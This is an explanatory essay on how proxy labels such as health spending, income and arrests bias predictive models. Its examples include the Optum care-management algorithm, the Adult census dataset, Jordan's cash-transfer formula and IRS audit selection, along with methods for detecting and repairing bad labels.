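The company was less accommodating in public. Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that sells the algorithm, called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many kinds of data besides cost to select patients. In its statement on the study's release, quoted in the AI Incident Database, UnitedHealth said that the researchers had confirmed the model to be "highly predictive of cost", which was true but which nobody had disputed. New York's financial regulator and its health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth in October 2019, telling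 it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it.

Optum's point about other data is stronger, and it can be partly tested with the hospital's enrolment records. Doctors there saw information from each patient's medical record and could have corrected the ranking. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of the risk score would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have given 26.9 per cent.

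The same records show that enrolled patients accounted for 3.3 per cent of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.4 per cent for the random draw within each band and 6.4 per cent for the selection by predicted health. On this measure, enrolled patients were no sicker than randomly drawn ones would have been, so human review at this hospital did little to correct the score. Enrolment also depended on things other than doctors' decisions, such as which practice a patient attended, and other hospitals may do better.

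### Recorded illness is a proxy too

*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) suggests the number of chronic diseases as a natural replacement for cost. However, that number comes from diagnosis codes, and a patient gets a diagnosis only by seeing a doctor. The paper also warns that the codes exist mainly for billing and can be wrong. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) predicts diabetes risk from diagnoses and uses public health research on how common the disease is to adjust for the difference between diagnosed and actual cases.

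*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that used age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed a person with diabetes. Everyone in the data had also been given a blood test, and comparing the model's scores with the test results showed that it underestimated the risk for all groups, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The doctors' records alone could not have shown this error.

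If Black patients' illnesses more often went unrecorded in the hospital's data as well, the real difference at the 97th percentile was greater than one condition, and the finding understates the bias. Training a model on recorded conditions would then only partly fix the problem, because the model would still rank those patients too low. The effect is probably smaller here than among Americans in general, because everyone in the sample had insurance.

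The blood pressure and blood sugar measurements are a partial answer, because they don't depend on a doctor having made a diagnosis. But a hospital has blood results only for patients who were tested. If doctors tested Black patients only when they seemed very ill, the results would exaggerate the gap. That is hard to rule out for HbA1c, the blood sugar measure, but less likely for blood pressure, which clinics measure routinely.

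Replacing cost with illness also keeps the first of the two assumptions, that the sickest patients benefit most. A person with five well-controlled conditions may gain less from a nurse's attention than a person with two that keep leading to emergency visits. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding the patients who would benefit most is a causal question, which requires estimating how each patient would fare with and without the programme. None of the three labels provides that estimate. A health system could get closer to an answer by offering some places to eligible patients at random, then comparing the health of those who got a place with that of those who didn't a year later.

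So the study does not establish that Black patients should have received 46.5 per cent of places, or 26.7 per cent. But total cost is still the best of the three labels only for forecasting total cost. The model trained on it finds the smallest share of chronic conditions, which makes it a poor choice for reaching the sickest people. Avoidable cost is a better label for preventing emergencies, and it also gives Black patients a higher share of places.

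### From spending to knee pain

In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) conclude from examples in health care that algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and spread it at scale. They argue that this bias is harder to detect than other kinds, as the hospital's nearly equal cost figures illustrate, and they expect the same forces to operate in other important social sectors. The earlier paper had already listed some possible examples, including arrest records, which partly reflect where police look, and supervisors' ratings, which can reflect prejudice.

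A different label can also make a model fairer than the experts it learns from. Mullainathan's slides, *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, pair the spending case with a study of knee osteoarthritis that he and Obermeyer both worked on. Radiologists grade the disease from X-rays on a scale from 0 to 4, which doctors developed decades ago among white British patients. Black patients report more pain than others with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something inside it that the grades don't measure.

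A model trained on the radiologists' grades would learn to miss whatever they miss, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict, from the X-ray, how much pain the patient reported. They used 25,049 images from 2,877 people and tested the network on another 1,295 people. In the test group, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same radiologist's grade and 6.1 points among patients with the same score from the network. The grades therefore accounted for 9 per cent of the racial gap and the network's scores for 43 per cent.

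Reported pain is also an imperfect label, because knee pain can have causes unrelated to the joint. But the network was given only the X-ray, so it could learn about those causes only if the image contained clues to them. It may have recognised race or income from the image and predicted more pain on that basis. The researchers found that its scores still predicted pain among people of the same race, income and education, though the relationship was only slightly weaker.

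The choice of patients mattered as well as the choice of label. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network's scores explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grades did. When they used training sets of the same size that included Black patients, the scores explained 4.9 times as much on average.

The pain study's result calls for caution. Its X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a publicly funded American collection. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes an experiment in which models trained on the same collection "predicted" whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, with AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans (Medical Independent, 2025). Knees contain no such information, so the models must have relied on incidental patterns, such as differences between X-ray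 machines. In a test relevant to this problem, the pain researchers had trained their network on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. The network still explained 31 per cent of the racial gap on average, compared with 7 per cent for the grades. That is less than the 43 per cent in the main result, but too much for one site's equipment to explain.

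Even the network leaves more than half of the racial gap unexplained. UNC School of Medicine's *Drs. Amanda Nelson, Kelli Allen Comment on a Study Using A.I* relays the view that psychological and social causes, including stress caused by racism, also need attention. *Socioeconomic Status and the Experience of Pain* (Cutler, Meara and Stewart, 2020) examined a related gap, in which people with less education report more knee pain. It found that physically demanding work and obesity each explained about a third of the difference, but psychological traits explained little.

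Later work on knees has often used labels with the same problem as health spending. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (2026) reviewed 33 studies and found that models predicting whether a patient would have surgery had the highest median AUC, 0.87. Surgery depends on access to care as well as on the state of the knee. Only 27 per cent of the studies tested a model on data from elsewhere.

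### Cost labels in 2025 and 2026

Health systems still buy software that uses cost. In an April article in HIT Consultant (2026), a vendor complains that many tools still emphasise past use of care, and so identify who was expensive rather than who is becoming ill. The vendor recommends estimating both the severity of disease and future cost. Vendors have an interest in disparaging competitors, so the complaint is weak evidence of how common the older tools are. But the recommendation shows that a company selling an alternative in 2026 still presented future cost as worth predicting.

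*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) used the original case to study which features a model should include. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compared the same three labels using a tool called AEquity. It reports that records from 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available, were enough to identify the least biased label. If that holds for other data, a hospital could compare labels before paying for a full model.

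Some health systems now use a different label. In April 2025, UC Davis Health described BE-FAIR, a model used to identify patients who could use help before they need emergency care or a hospital stay. Its label is close to the avoidable-cost label in the 2019 experiment, but it counts events instead of dollars. This Week Health's *UC Davis Health Unveils AI Model to Improve Care and Equity* reports that, even with this label, a review after the first year found that the model underpredicted hospitalisation for African American and Hispanic patients, and the team adjusted it.

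That error was easier to find than the one in Impact Pro, because the model's predictions of its own label were wrong and the hospital could prove it with admissions records. The hospital could not have used those records to find out how many patients had needed a hospital bed but never got one.

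## What goes wrong when income is the proxy?

Health systems used spending as a label because they already had the bills, and income is tempting for the same reason. Employers report it, tax offices check it, and it comes in the same units for everyone. Lenders, recruiters and governments use it as a proxy for at least three things: whether a person can repay a loan, how skilled the person is, and how much help a household needs. Income leaves out something different in each case, so the errors affect different people.

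### Ability to repay, skill and need

Ability to repay depends on how much of a person's income is already committed. Suppose two applicants each earn $4,000 a month. One lives alone, pays $1,200 in rent and has no debts. The other supports two children and pays $1,800 in rent and $900 on older loans. After rent and debts, the first has $2,800 left and the second has $1,300, so a new loan costing $600 a month would take about a fifth of the first applicant's remaining money and nearly half of the second's. Judging by income alone overestimates the parent's ability to repay, and underestimates that of a retired couple with a small pension and large savings or a cleaner whose customers pay in cash.

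Lenders normally use income as a feature and train on repayment. A model trained this way can learn from past loans how well income predicts repayment, and give income little weight if it predicts badly. The model will still make errors about people whose debts aren't in its data, but training on repayment limits those errors. When income is itself the label, training can't correct for a weak link between income and repayment.

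Adding other features can create new problems. A paper that Black and Stoyanovich reprint in *Responsibility in the Data Science Lifecycle* describes Upstart, an American lender whose model used applicants' education, including the name of their college. In 2020 Upstart and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, agreed to an outside investigation. The investigators found a legally relevant difference in how often the model selected Black and White applicants. They then tried many combinations of features and found a model with a smaller difference, but it was less accurate. Upstart had also updated its own model before they finished.

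Income is a worse measure of skill because employers set pay and may pay equally skilled people differently, as in the recruiter example. *Automated Neglect* (2023), a Human Rights Watch report on cash assistance in Jordan, cites two estimates of the pay gap in the country's private sector. The International Labour Organization estimated that men's median wage was 7 per cent higher than women's. The World Bank compared women and men in similar jobs with similar education and experience, and found that the women earned about 17 per cent less. Discrimination may not explain all of the 17 per cent, but a recruiter who compared only the medians would probably underestimate how much income understates women's skill. Annual income also depends on hours worked, so someone who works half-time while caring for a parent earns half as much as a full-time colleague with the same hourly pay.

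Need depends on the whole household. A couple and a family of seven can have the same income but different needs, and so can a healthy person and one with large medical bills. A family whose grandmother looks after the children needs less cash than one that pays for a nursery. Ranking by income therefore puts large families and sick people too low on the list for help, and people with savings but little income too high.

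### The UCI Adult dataset

Much of the research on fair machine learning relies on Adult, a dataset whose label is income. It comes from a 1994 survey by the US Census Bureau, and the University of California, Irvine (UCI) distributes it. Each of its 48,842 rows describes a person by 14 features, including age, sex and race. The label is whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) counted more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that had used the dataset. The earliest it found, from 2009, used Adult partly because it records traits such as sex and race.

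Researchers using the Adult dataset usually treat a predicted income above $50,000 as the favourable outcome, as if it were a loan or a job, and check whether men and women receive it equally often. But the people in the dataset are not applying for anything. A method that does well on this test makes a model's income predictions more equal between men and women. Whether that would help anyone depends on what an organisation does with the predictions.

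The $50,000 threshold causes a further problem. In 1994, it was the 76th percentile of income for the US population, but the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Ding and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple standard model, and measured its accuracy for each group.

| Group | Percentile of a $50,000 income | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76th | 85.0% |
| Black people | 88th | 91.4% |
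| Women | 89th | 92.7% |

Guessing "below $50,000" for every woman would be right about 89 per cent of the time. The model improves on that by less than 4 percentage points, compared with about 9 points when the same guess is made for everyone, even though it seems to serve Black people and women best.

To find out how much the threshold mattered, Ding and colleagues needed incomes in dollars, which Adult doesn't contain. They matched its columns against more than 400 variables in the original survey and reconstructed a close copy with 49,531 rows. They then varied the threshold from $6,000 to $70,000 and trained a new model at each value. They also tested three ways of making the model fairer: changing the data before training, adding a constraint during training, and adjusting the model's cut-offs afterwards.

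Accuracy and the gaps between men and women both varied substantially with the income threshold. Giving men and women equal rates of positive predictions reduced accuracy much more near $25,000, close to the median income of the time, than near $50,000. A researcher who tested only at $50,000 would have underestimated how much accuracy the methods lose in decisions about people on ordinary incomes. At the highest thresholds, so few people counted as positive that the methods were hard to compare.

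Ding and colleagues also published larger datasets to replace Adult. The closest equivalent has nearly 1.6 million rows from 2018. A model trained on it correctly identified 66.5 per cent of the White people who earned more than $50,000 and 51.7 per cent of the Black people who did, a gap of 14.8 points, compared with 11.5 points in the 1994 data. The comparison is rough because $50,000 was worth less in 2018, but over a million more rows did not close the gap. Adjusting the cut-offs to equalise positive predictions by race reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent in some states and nearly 5 per cent in others.

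Researchers still use Adult. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found it in 48 studies, more than any other dataset; German Credit was second, with 37. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) uses it for two of six tests. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) includes both Adult and the replacement, and sets the replacement's threshold at the median, $38,000. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests on the newer census data and uses Adult as one of several further checks. Adult does little harm as one benchmark among many, especially alongside a dataset with a different threshold, but a paper that tests only on Adult gives weak grounds for using its method on loans or benefits.

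### Predicting income to sell a credit card

The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) used the Adult dataset in a finance demonstration. An imaginary company trains a model to find people with incomes above $50,000, so that it can advertise a premium credit card to them. CDEI points out that a real company should look for better data, because Adult's data are American and date from 1994. Men outnumber women almost two to one in the dataset, and White people outnumber Black people nine to one.

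The demonstration also considers a rule that lets the company advertise to men and women at different rates if the difference comes from the hours they work. CDEI is unsure about this rule, because women may work fewer paid hours under social pressure to stay at home and raise children. The effect of that pressure would then count as a legitimate reason not to advertise to them.

Income is the target if the company simply wants to reach high earners, but it is a proxy if the company wants people who will pay the card's fee and use it. As a proxy, it misses retired people with savings and parents at home who share a partner's earnings. Not seeing an advertisement does them little harm, but the harm would grow if the company later used the same scores to decide who could have a card or how much credit to offer.

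### Estimating income to find the poor

Governments that give cash to poor households often can't look up household incomes, because many people work informally. Many of these governments estimate income with a *proxy means test*. Statisticians use a household survey to work out how income or spending varies with traits that are easier to check, such as owning a car, then apply the resulting weights to applicants. The test uses these traits as a proxy for income and income as a proxy for need, so errors can enter at both steps.

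Jordan's National Aid Fund developed such a test with the World Bank and the country's statistics department, and uses it for the Unified Cash Transfer programme, still often called by its earlier name, Takaful. In 2023 the fund declined to give the weights to Human Rights Watch, but *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact* (Janz and Nimeh, 2025) includes a full set based on a survey from 2017 and 2018. Cars and higher utility bills raise a household's estimated income. In tests of this kind, the weights usually add up to the logarithm of income or spending. If that holds here, the test rates a household with one 20-year-old car about 30 per cent better off than an otherwise identical household without a car. That could raise an estimate from 100 dinars per person a month to 130, which is above the cut-off of 119.2 for receiving cash.

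The printed weights also conflict with the fund's statement to Human Rights Watch that a household headed by a woman is more likely to qualify than an otherwise identical one headed by a man. In the printed version, a female head raises the estimate slightly, which makes the household less likely to qualify. The fund said that it changes the weights constantly, so its statement may describe a different version. Applicants could not check because the fund did not share the weights.

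The fund takes the higher of a household's estimated and reported incomes and divides it by the number of people in the household. This guards against under-reporting but stops errors from cancelling out. Suppose two households of the same size each have 500 dinars a month and report it truthfully, and the test estimates 400 for one and 600 for the other. The estimates are right on average, but the fund ranks the households using incomes of 500 and 600. Janz and Nimeh recommend using the estimate alone. That would remove the upward bias in this example, but each household's estimate would still be wrong by 100 dinars.

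Human Rights Watch conducted 70 interviews, 36 of them with Takaful applicants, and found hardships that the formula missed. A tailor in Amman had borrowed 12,000 dinars for rent, bills and other basic needs, and believed that owning the business was why the family lost its support. Villagers in the south needed old cars to fetch water. The formula treats higher electricity use as a sign of comfort, but poor families often live in badly insulated flats that are expensive to heat.

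The application form also caused errors. Ten applicants said they had raised their stated income or lowered their stated expenses because the website rejected forms on which expenses exceeded income. Reported income replaces the estimate when it is higher, so some of these applicants may have hurt their own chances.

The fund's definition of a household excludes others because it counts only Jordanian citizens, and Jordanian women generally can't pass citizenship to their children if the father is foreign. Human Rights Watch describes a Jordanian woman whom the fund treated as living alone, although she had an Egyptian husband and four children. The family had 300 dinars a month. By the printed formula, that is 300 dinars per person if only she counts, far above the cut-off, but 50 if her husband and children count too.

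These interviews were not a random sample, so they are better evidence of how the formula fails than of how often it fails. The fund replied that only two things disqualify a household on their own, a car less than five years old or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars, and that about a quarter of recipients own cars. It also said that applicants may list expenses up to about 20 per cent above their income. The World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024) estimates that payments reached 62 per cent of the poor in 2021, and cites an estimate that the programme cut the poverty rate by 1.4 percentage points. The International Labour Organization, as cited by Human Rights Watch, put coverage at less than a third of those officially poor. Temporary pandemic payments may explain part of the difference.

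A limited budget also explains many refusals. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, so most would have missed out even with a perfect ranking. By November 2026, about 250,000 households were receiving monthly aid from the fund, according to Khaberni's *250 ألف أسرة أردنية تتلقى معونات شهرية من صندوق المعونة الوطنية* (2026).

Janz and Nimeh report that about 2.5 per cent of households that qualified by rank received no payments, and about 1.3 per cent of those that didn't qualify were paid. These low figures show that the fund followed its ranking closely. Testing how well the ranking identifies the poor would require comparing it with direct measurements of applicants' living standards.

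Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to stop estimating income and instead pay benefits to all children, disabled people and old people. It cites an estimate that a modest package would cost 280 million dinars in its first year. The World Bank puts the cash programme's 2023 budget at 240 million, and considers targeting one of the most cost-effective options for governments with little money. Universal benefits would avoid errors in estimating income, but on the same budget, the poorest households that now qualify would probably receive less. The better choice depends partly on how many poor households the formula misses, so Human Rights Watch also asks the government to publish the formula's error rates.

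When the pandemic began, Togo had no national registry of households, so its government used mobile-phone records to estimate who was poor enough for emergency payments. A 2022 study by Emily Aiken and colleagues found that this method missed fewer poor people than choosing recipients by region would have, but more than a full household registry would. Phone records are a reasonable stopgap in an emergency when the alternative is cruder, but they contain little information about people who share a phone or don't have one.

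### Which taxpayers should the tax office audit?

Income can also show who bears a model's burdens. Since the 1970s, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has used models to help choose whom to audit. In 2014 it audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than any other group except people earning nearly $1 million. Yet random audits show that high earners are more likely to understate their tax, and by larger amounts.

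*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) tests whether the choice of label contributes to this mismatch. The data came from 71,900 audits from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had chosen at random, so they did not depend on whom earlier models had picked. Some models predicted whether a taxpayer had understated their tax by more than $200, and others predicted the amount understated. Each model selected the 0.644 per cent of taxpayers with the highest predictions, about 1.1 million people a year. The table compares a simple linear model with a random forest, a more flexible method that combines many decision trees.

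| Label | Model | Tax recovered per year | Audits finding no significant error | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether tax was understated | Linear | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Whether tax was understated | Random forest | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Amount understated | Random forest | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

With the yes-or-no label, the random forest almost always found someone who had understated their tax, but it recovered half as much tax as the simpler model. It selected mainly people with lower-middle and middle incomes and nobody in the top fifth, because errors at lower incomes are easier to predict. Predicting the amount understated moved audits towards high earners and more than tripled the tax recovered.

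Black and colleagues also tried keeping the yes-or-no label and adding standard fairness constraints across income groups. A constraint meant to equalise audit rates lowered the tax recovered to $2.75 billion. Another, meant to equalise them separately among compliant and non-compliant taxpayers, lowered it to about $0.5 billion. Changing the label spread audits more fairly across incomes than any of these constraints did, and it raised revenue.

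With the new label, more honest taxpayers would be audited. At 1.1 million audits a year, the number that find no significant error would rise from about 39,000 to about 262,000. Earlier research found that random audits miss some evasion by high earners, so the amounts recorded for them are probably too low.

A better label would not be enough if the IRS went on choosing the cheapest cases. When Black and colleagues replaced the fixed number of audits with a budget of $125 million and chose audits by return per dollar spent, nearly all of them fell on low earners, whichever label they used. Auditing someone in the top tenth of incomes can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. The IRS audits many poorer people by letter and treats a missing reply as an admission, while it audits richer people more often in person. In one study of letter audits of a tax credit for low earners,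 up to 75 per cent went against the taxpayer because the mail was undeliverable or the reply was missing or inadequate. Some of those people may have been entitled to the credit.

### When is income a fair choice?

Income is sometimes the real target. A finance ministry that forecasts income tax needs to predict income, and a benefit with a legal income limit requires officials to find out who is below it. Even as a proxy, income is easier to check than a person's own account of hardship, and less intrusive to collect than details of debts, illnesses and family. Jordan's registry draws on 37 government agencies, which gives the state a great deal of information about people who are in the registry mainly because they need money.

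Where income stands in for something else, it is a fair choice if the following conditions hold:

- Someone has compared it with a direct measure of the target, in a sample that includes the people it is most likely to misjudge.
- The unit suits the decision. Need calls for household income adjusted for everyone who lives on it, while a comparison of wages calls for hourly pay.
- People with no recorded income, or with a wrong record, have another way to show their circumstances.
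- The organisation chose the threshold for its own decision and knows how the results change when it moves.

A lender can meet these conditions if it uses income alongside debts and trains on repayment. A cash programme can also meet them, but it fails the second if it counts only citizens as household members. A recruiter who uses income to measure skill will find the first condition hard to meet, because it requires a direct measure of skill. If the recruiter had that measure, they could train on it instead of income.

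## How can a bad proxy be found and repaired?

Like the recruiter, most organisations that train on a proxy have no measurements of the target, and their held-back records contain the same label errors as the training data. If they choose the model that is most accurate on those records, they can end up with the worse one, as the recruiter would. The recruiter's model predicts income exactly, so it makes no errors on the held-back records. A model that valued everyone's skill exactly would be $8,000 above the recorded income of every member of group B, a typical (root mean squared) error of about $5,700 across the two groups.

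Guerdan and colleagues therefore recommend gathering several kinds of evidence about the label itself.

### Questioning the label

Social scientists faced this problem long before machine learning, because nobody can observe depression or intelligence directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach apply the social scientists' checks to the labels and features of models. Reliability is whether repeated measurements agree. Construct validity is whether they capture the intended concept, and it breaks down into narrower questions, including these:

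- *Content validity*: does the label cover the whole concept and nothing else? Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to detect benefit fraud, but its label was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which included honest mistakes.
- *Convergent validity*: does the label agree with other measures of the same thing? If spending measures illness, people with the same spending should have similar blood pressure.
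- *Discriminant validity*: does the label also capture something it shouldn't? Income does if it varies with group among equally skilled people.
- *Consequential validity*: what happens once an organisation acts on the measure? A school that is judged on its pass rate may turn away weak pupils.

A team needs a written definition of the target to answer any of these questions, and some also require another measure. The answers are matters of judgement, with no pass mark.

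Developers can check whether outcomes agree by training a model on one and testing how well it predicts the others. A child welfare agency could do this with records of whether investigators confirmed an allegation, whether someone reported the family again, whether the child entered foster care, and whether the child went to hospital. If the model predicts all the other outcomes well, that is evidence for the label it was trained on. The experiment with three health labels used the same idea. The method fails when the outcomes share an error. Neighbours and teachers may report poor families more readily, which would affect the first three outcomes, so hospital visits for injuries would be a more independent check.

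A sensitivity analysis calculates how large the gap between label and target must be to overturn a conclusion. The recruiter rejects a member of B with a predicted income of $45,000, which is a mistake if employers underpay B by $5,000 or more. The recruiter can compare that figure with published estimates of the pay gap. Guerdan and colleagues cite a method by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues that calculates how much label error a fairness result can withstand. Such an analysis doesn't measure the actual error, and existing methods mostly handle one source of bias at a time, although real labels often have several.

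The easiest check is a thought experiment called the *oracle test*, which Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues proposed in work on child welfare. A team imagines that the model predicts its label perfectly, then asks what worries would remain. For example, a perfect forecast of health spending would still rank a sick person who can't get to a doctor below a healthier person who can. The test needs no data, so a team can run it before collecting any. But it finds only the problems the team can think of, and it doesn't show how large they are.

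### Testing for a forbidden target

St George's Medical School in London withdrew an admissions algorithm that had learned from past decisions to screen out women and racial minorities. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, the statistician Amanda Coston proposes a test that might catch such a model before anyone uses it. The tester names an outcome that the model should not be predicting, such as an applicant's race, and one or more acceptable stand-ins for the target, such as grades. The test then has four steps:

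1. Use some held-back records to convert the model's score into a probability for each outcome separately. The score may reveal race even if it was never meant as a probability of belonging to a race.
2. On other records, calculate each person's *loss* for each outcome, a penalty that grows as the probability gets further from what happened.
3. Check whether the losses for the forbidden outcome tend to be larger. With one acceptable outcome, a standard test on the differences is enough. With several, rank each person's losses and compare the average rank of the forbidden outcome with the ranks that random shuffling produces.
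4. When testing several models or traits, demand stronger evidence from each test (Holm's correction), so that the chance of any false pass stays at 5 per cent.

The test starts by assuming that the model predicts the forbidden outcome at least as well as an acceptable one, and the model passes only if the data contradict this. A model that doesn't pass may be faulty, or the sample may be too small to tell.

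Coston tried the test on American law school data. The models used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. An ordinary model passed for gender, which was predicted worse than all three acceptable outcomes for 45.7 per cent of people and better than all three for only 2.4 per cent. It did not pass for race, which was predicted better than all three for 91 per cent. A model trained to hide race did not pass either.

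The race result is hard to interpret because 93 per cent of the people in the data are White. Someone who knew nothing about an applicant could put the chance of being White at 93 per cent, and the loss would be only 0.07 for each White applicant. Someone who knew nothing about whether an applicant's grades were above the median would have a loss of 0.69. Coston presents the first step as a remedy for differences in how common the outcomes are, but it doesn't remove this difference. Even a model with no information about race would fail unless it predicted grades extremely well.

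The result for the model trained to hide race may reflect little more than the make-up of the data. The evidence against the ordinary model is better because its AUC, which doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades.

The test was also inconclusive for COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use for defendants. COMPAS did not clearly predict re-arrest within two years better than it predicted being under 25. The result for race was borderline, with a p-value of 0.0255, just above the corrected threshold of 0.025. Even a clear pass would not have shown that re-arrest is a good measure of crime, as Coston acknowledges. The tester must also know which outcome to forbid. To find the flaw in the health model, a tester would have had to list high spending as the forbidden outcome, which would have required already suspecting the label.

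### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

A team that can't replace a doubtful label can still choose its features. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, by Michael Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel, proves that the usual advice to include every available feature can fail when the label isn't the target. The reason usually given for that advice is that training will ignore any feature that doesn't help.

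Let Y* be the target, Y the label, X the features already in the model and Z a possible extra one. Let f be the average label given X, and g the average label given both X and Z. The theorem compares their squared errors on the target:

E[(g − Y*)²] − E[(f − Y*)²] = E[Var(g | X)] − 2 · E[Cov(g, Y* | X)]

The left side is the extra error from adding Z. On the right, the variance term, which can't be negative, measures how much Z moves the predictions among people with the same X. The covariance term measures how far those movements follow the target. If they go against the target or are unrelated to it, adding Z increases the error.

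When the model is linear in Z, this means a team should leave a feature out if, given the other features, its correlations with the label and with the target have opposite signs. The team should also leave it out if it changes the predictions but has no correlation with the target. This rule doesn't catch every harmful feature, because one whose correlations have the same sign can still do harm if its correlation with the target is too weak. But if the label differs from the target only by independent noise, extra features generally help.

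In the recruiter's data, group has no relation to skill once the other features are known. Deleting group lowers the typical error on skill, valued in dollars, from about $5,700 to $4,000. Adding occupation then raises the error to $5,100. Deleting group was therefore worthwhile, even though the average pay penalty remained in the predictions.

Among people with the same number of past arrests, living in a heavily policed neighbourhood can predict more future arrests but less future offending. Suppose two people each have three past arrests, and police patrol one person's neighbourhood much more heavily. Three arrests might follow from ten offences there, but from thirty in the other neighbourhood. The person in the heavily policed area has probably offended less, and so will probably offend less in future, but is more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests learns to rate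 that person as the greater risk.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulate this with variables that all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Policing and behaviour each affect arrests with a strength of 0.4, and past behaviour has a correlation of 0.4 with future behaviour. If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, their equations imply the following typical errors:

| Features | Error on future arrests | Error on future offending |
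|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.91 | 1.07 |

Predicting the average for everyone would give an error of 1.00, so the model with more information is worse at predicting offending than no model. A team that tested the models on held-back arrest records would still choose it. If neighbourhood affects behaviour strongly enough, including it improves predictions of both arrests and offending.

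The first of the paper's two case studies uses 25,918 felony cases from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. One model used age and number of past arrests to predict re-arrest, and another added whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The researchers couldn't tell from the records who went on to offend, so they simulated offending under a range of assumptions. The smaller model predicted offending better if people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than others of the same age and arrest record, while the larger model did better if they were sufficiently more likely to offend.

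The second case study also concerns health spending and uses a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. It compared two models that predicted future cost. One used 150 features, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. For each model, the researchers counted the selected patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size they tried, up to about 20,000 places, and it also selected more Black patients. A hospital that had only cost labels could therefore have improved its programme by removing those 22 features.

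The researchers could check that result in the hospital data, which include a measure of illness, but not in the arrest data. The rule needs two correlations, and the records supply only the one with the label. The other involves the unobserved target, so it has to come from theory or outside evidence. Two analysts who disagree about crime in heavily policed districts will make opposite choices about the same feature, and collecting more arrest records cannot show which of them is right.

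Outside evidence sometimes exists. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones. It found that police ticketed drivers at different rates in different neighbourhoods, even after accounting for how much people sped.

### Replacing or correcting the label

The most direct repair is to train the model on a better label from the same records, as when chronic conditions replaced spending. This works only if the records contain a better label.

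Combining several measures into an index can help if their errors differ. But spending, diagnoses and prescriptions all miss illness in people who never see a doctor, so their average misses it too. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) describes a similar problem for social scientists who use language models to label texts. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether censors delete online posts that accuse officials of corruption, and uses three models to identify those posts. A majority vote may make fewer mistakes than any one model. But if the remaining mistakes are more common among deleted posts, they can bias the answer, even when more than 90 per cent of the labels are right.

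Egami and Shin use the pattern of agreement among three or more measures to estimate how often each is wrong, then correct the later analysis. Their method needs no correct labels, but it assumes that the measures' errors are independent of one another among cases with the same true answer and observed features, such as how complex a text is. The three hospital records would violate this assumption unless the data also showed who had access to a doctor.

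Where an organisation can afford it, the best repair is to measure the target directly for a small random sample, because the other methods have to assume how the proxy goes wrong. The recruiter could pay 200 people from each group to do a day's trial work and compare the results with their incomes. If the gap between income and the value of skill varies between people with a standard deviation of $5,000, 200 trials per group are enough to estimate each group's average gap to within about $700. That is precise enough to detect an $8,000 penalty and correct for it. Even a sample too small to train a model can show which features help to predict the target. The sample must include the kinds of people the recruiter normally rejects, and the trial work must itself be a good measure of skill.

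If direct measurement is impossible, published research on how the label goes wrong can sometimes substitute for it. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Jonas Mikhaeil, Andrew Gelman and Philip Greengard build models with two layers. In the first, the features predict the target. In the second, the target and some of the features together produce the label. The models are Bayesian, so the user first states how plausible different values of each unknown number are (a *prior*), then uses the data to revise those judgements.

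Their main example is a model that predicts diabetes from an American health survey, with a doctor's diagnosis as the label. Earlier research found that 29 per cent of diabetics without health insurance were undiagnosed, compared with 16 per cent of those with insurance. If 14 per cent of each group has the disease, only about 10 per cent of uninsured people and 12 per cent of insured people have a diagnosis. The model assumes that doctors diagnose diabetes only above a certain severity, and that this threshold is higher for uninsured people. The researchers set both thresholds from the earlier research, trained the model on diagnoses, and checked its predictions against blood tests.

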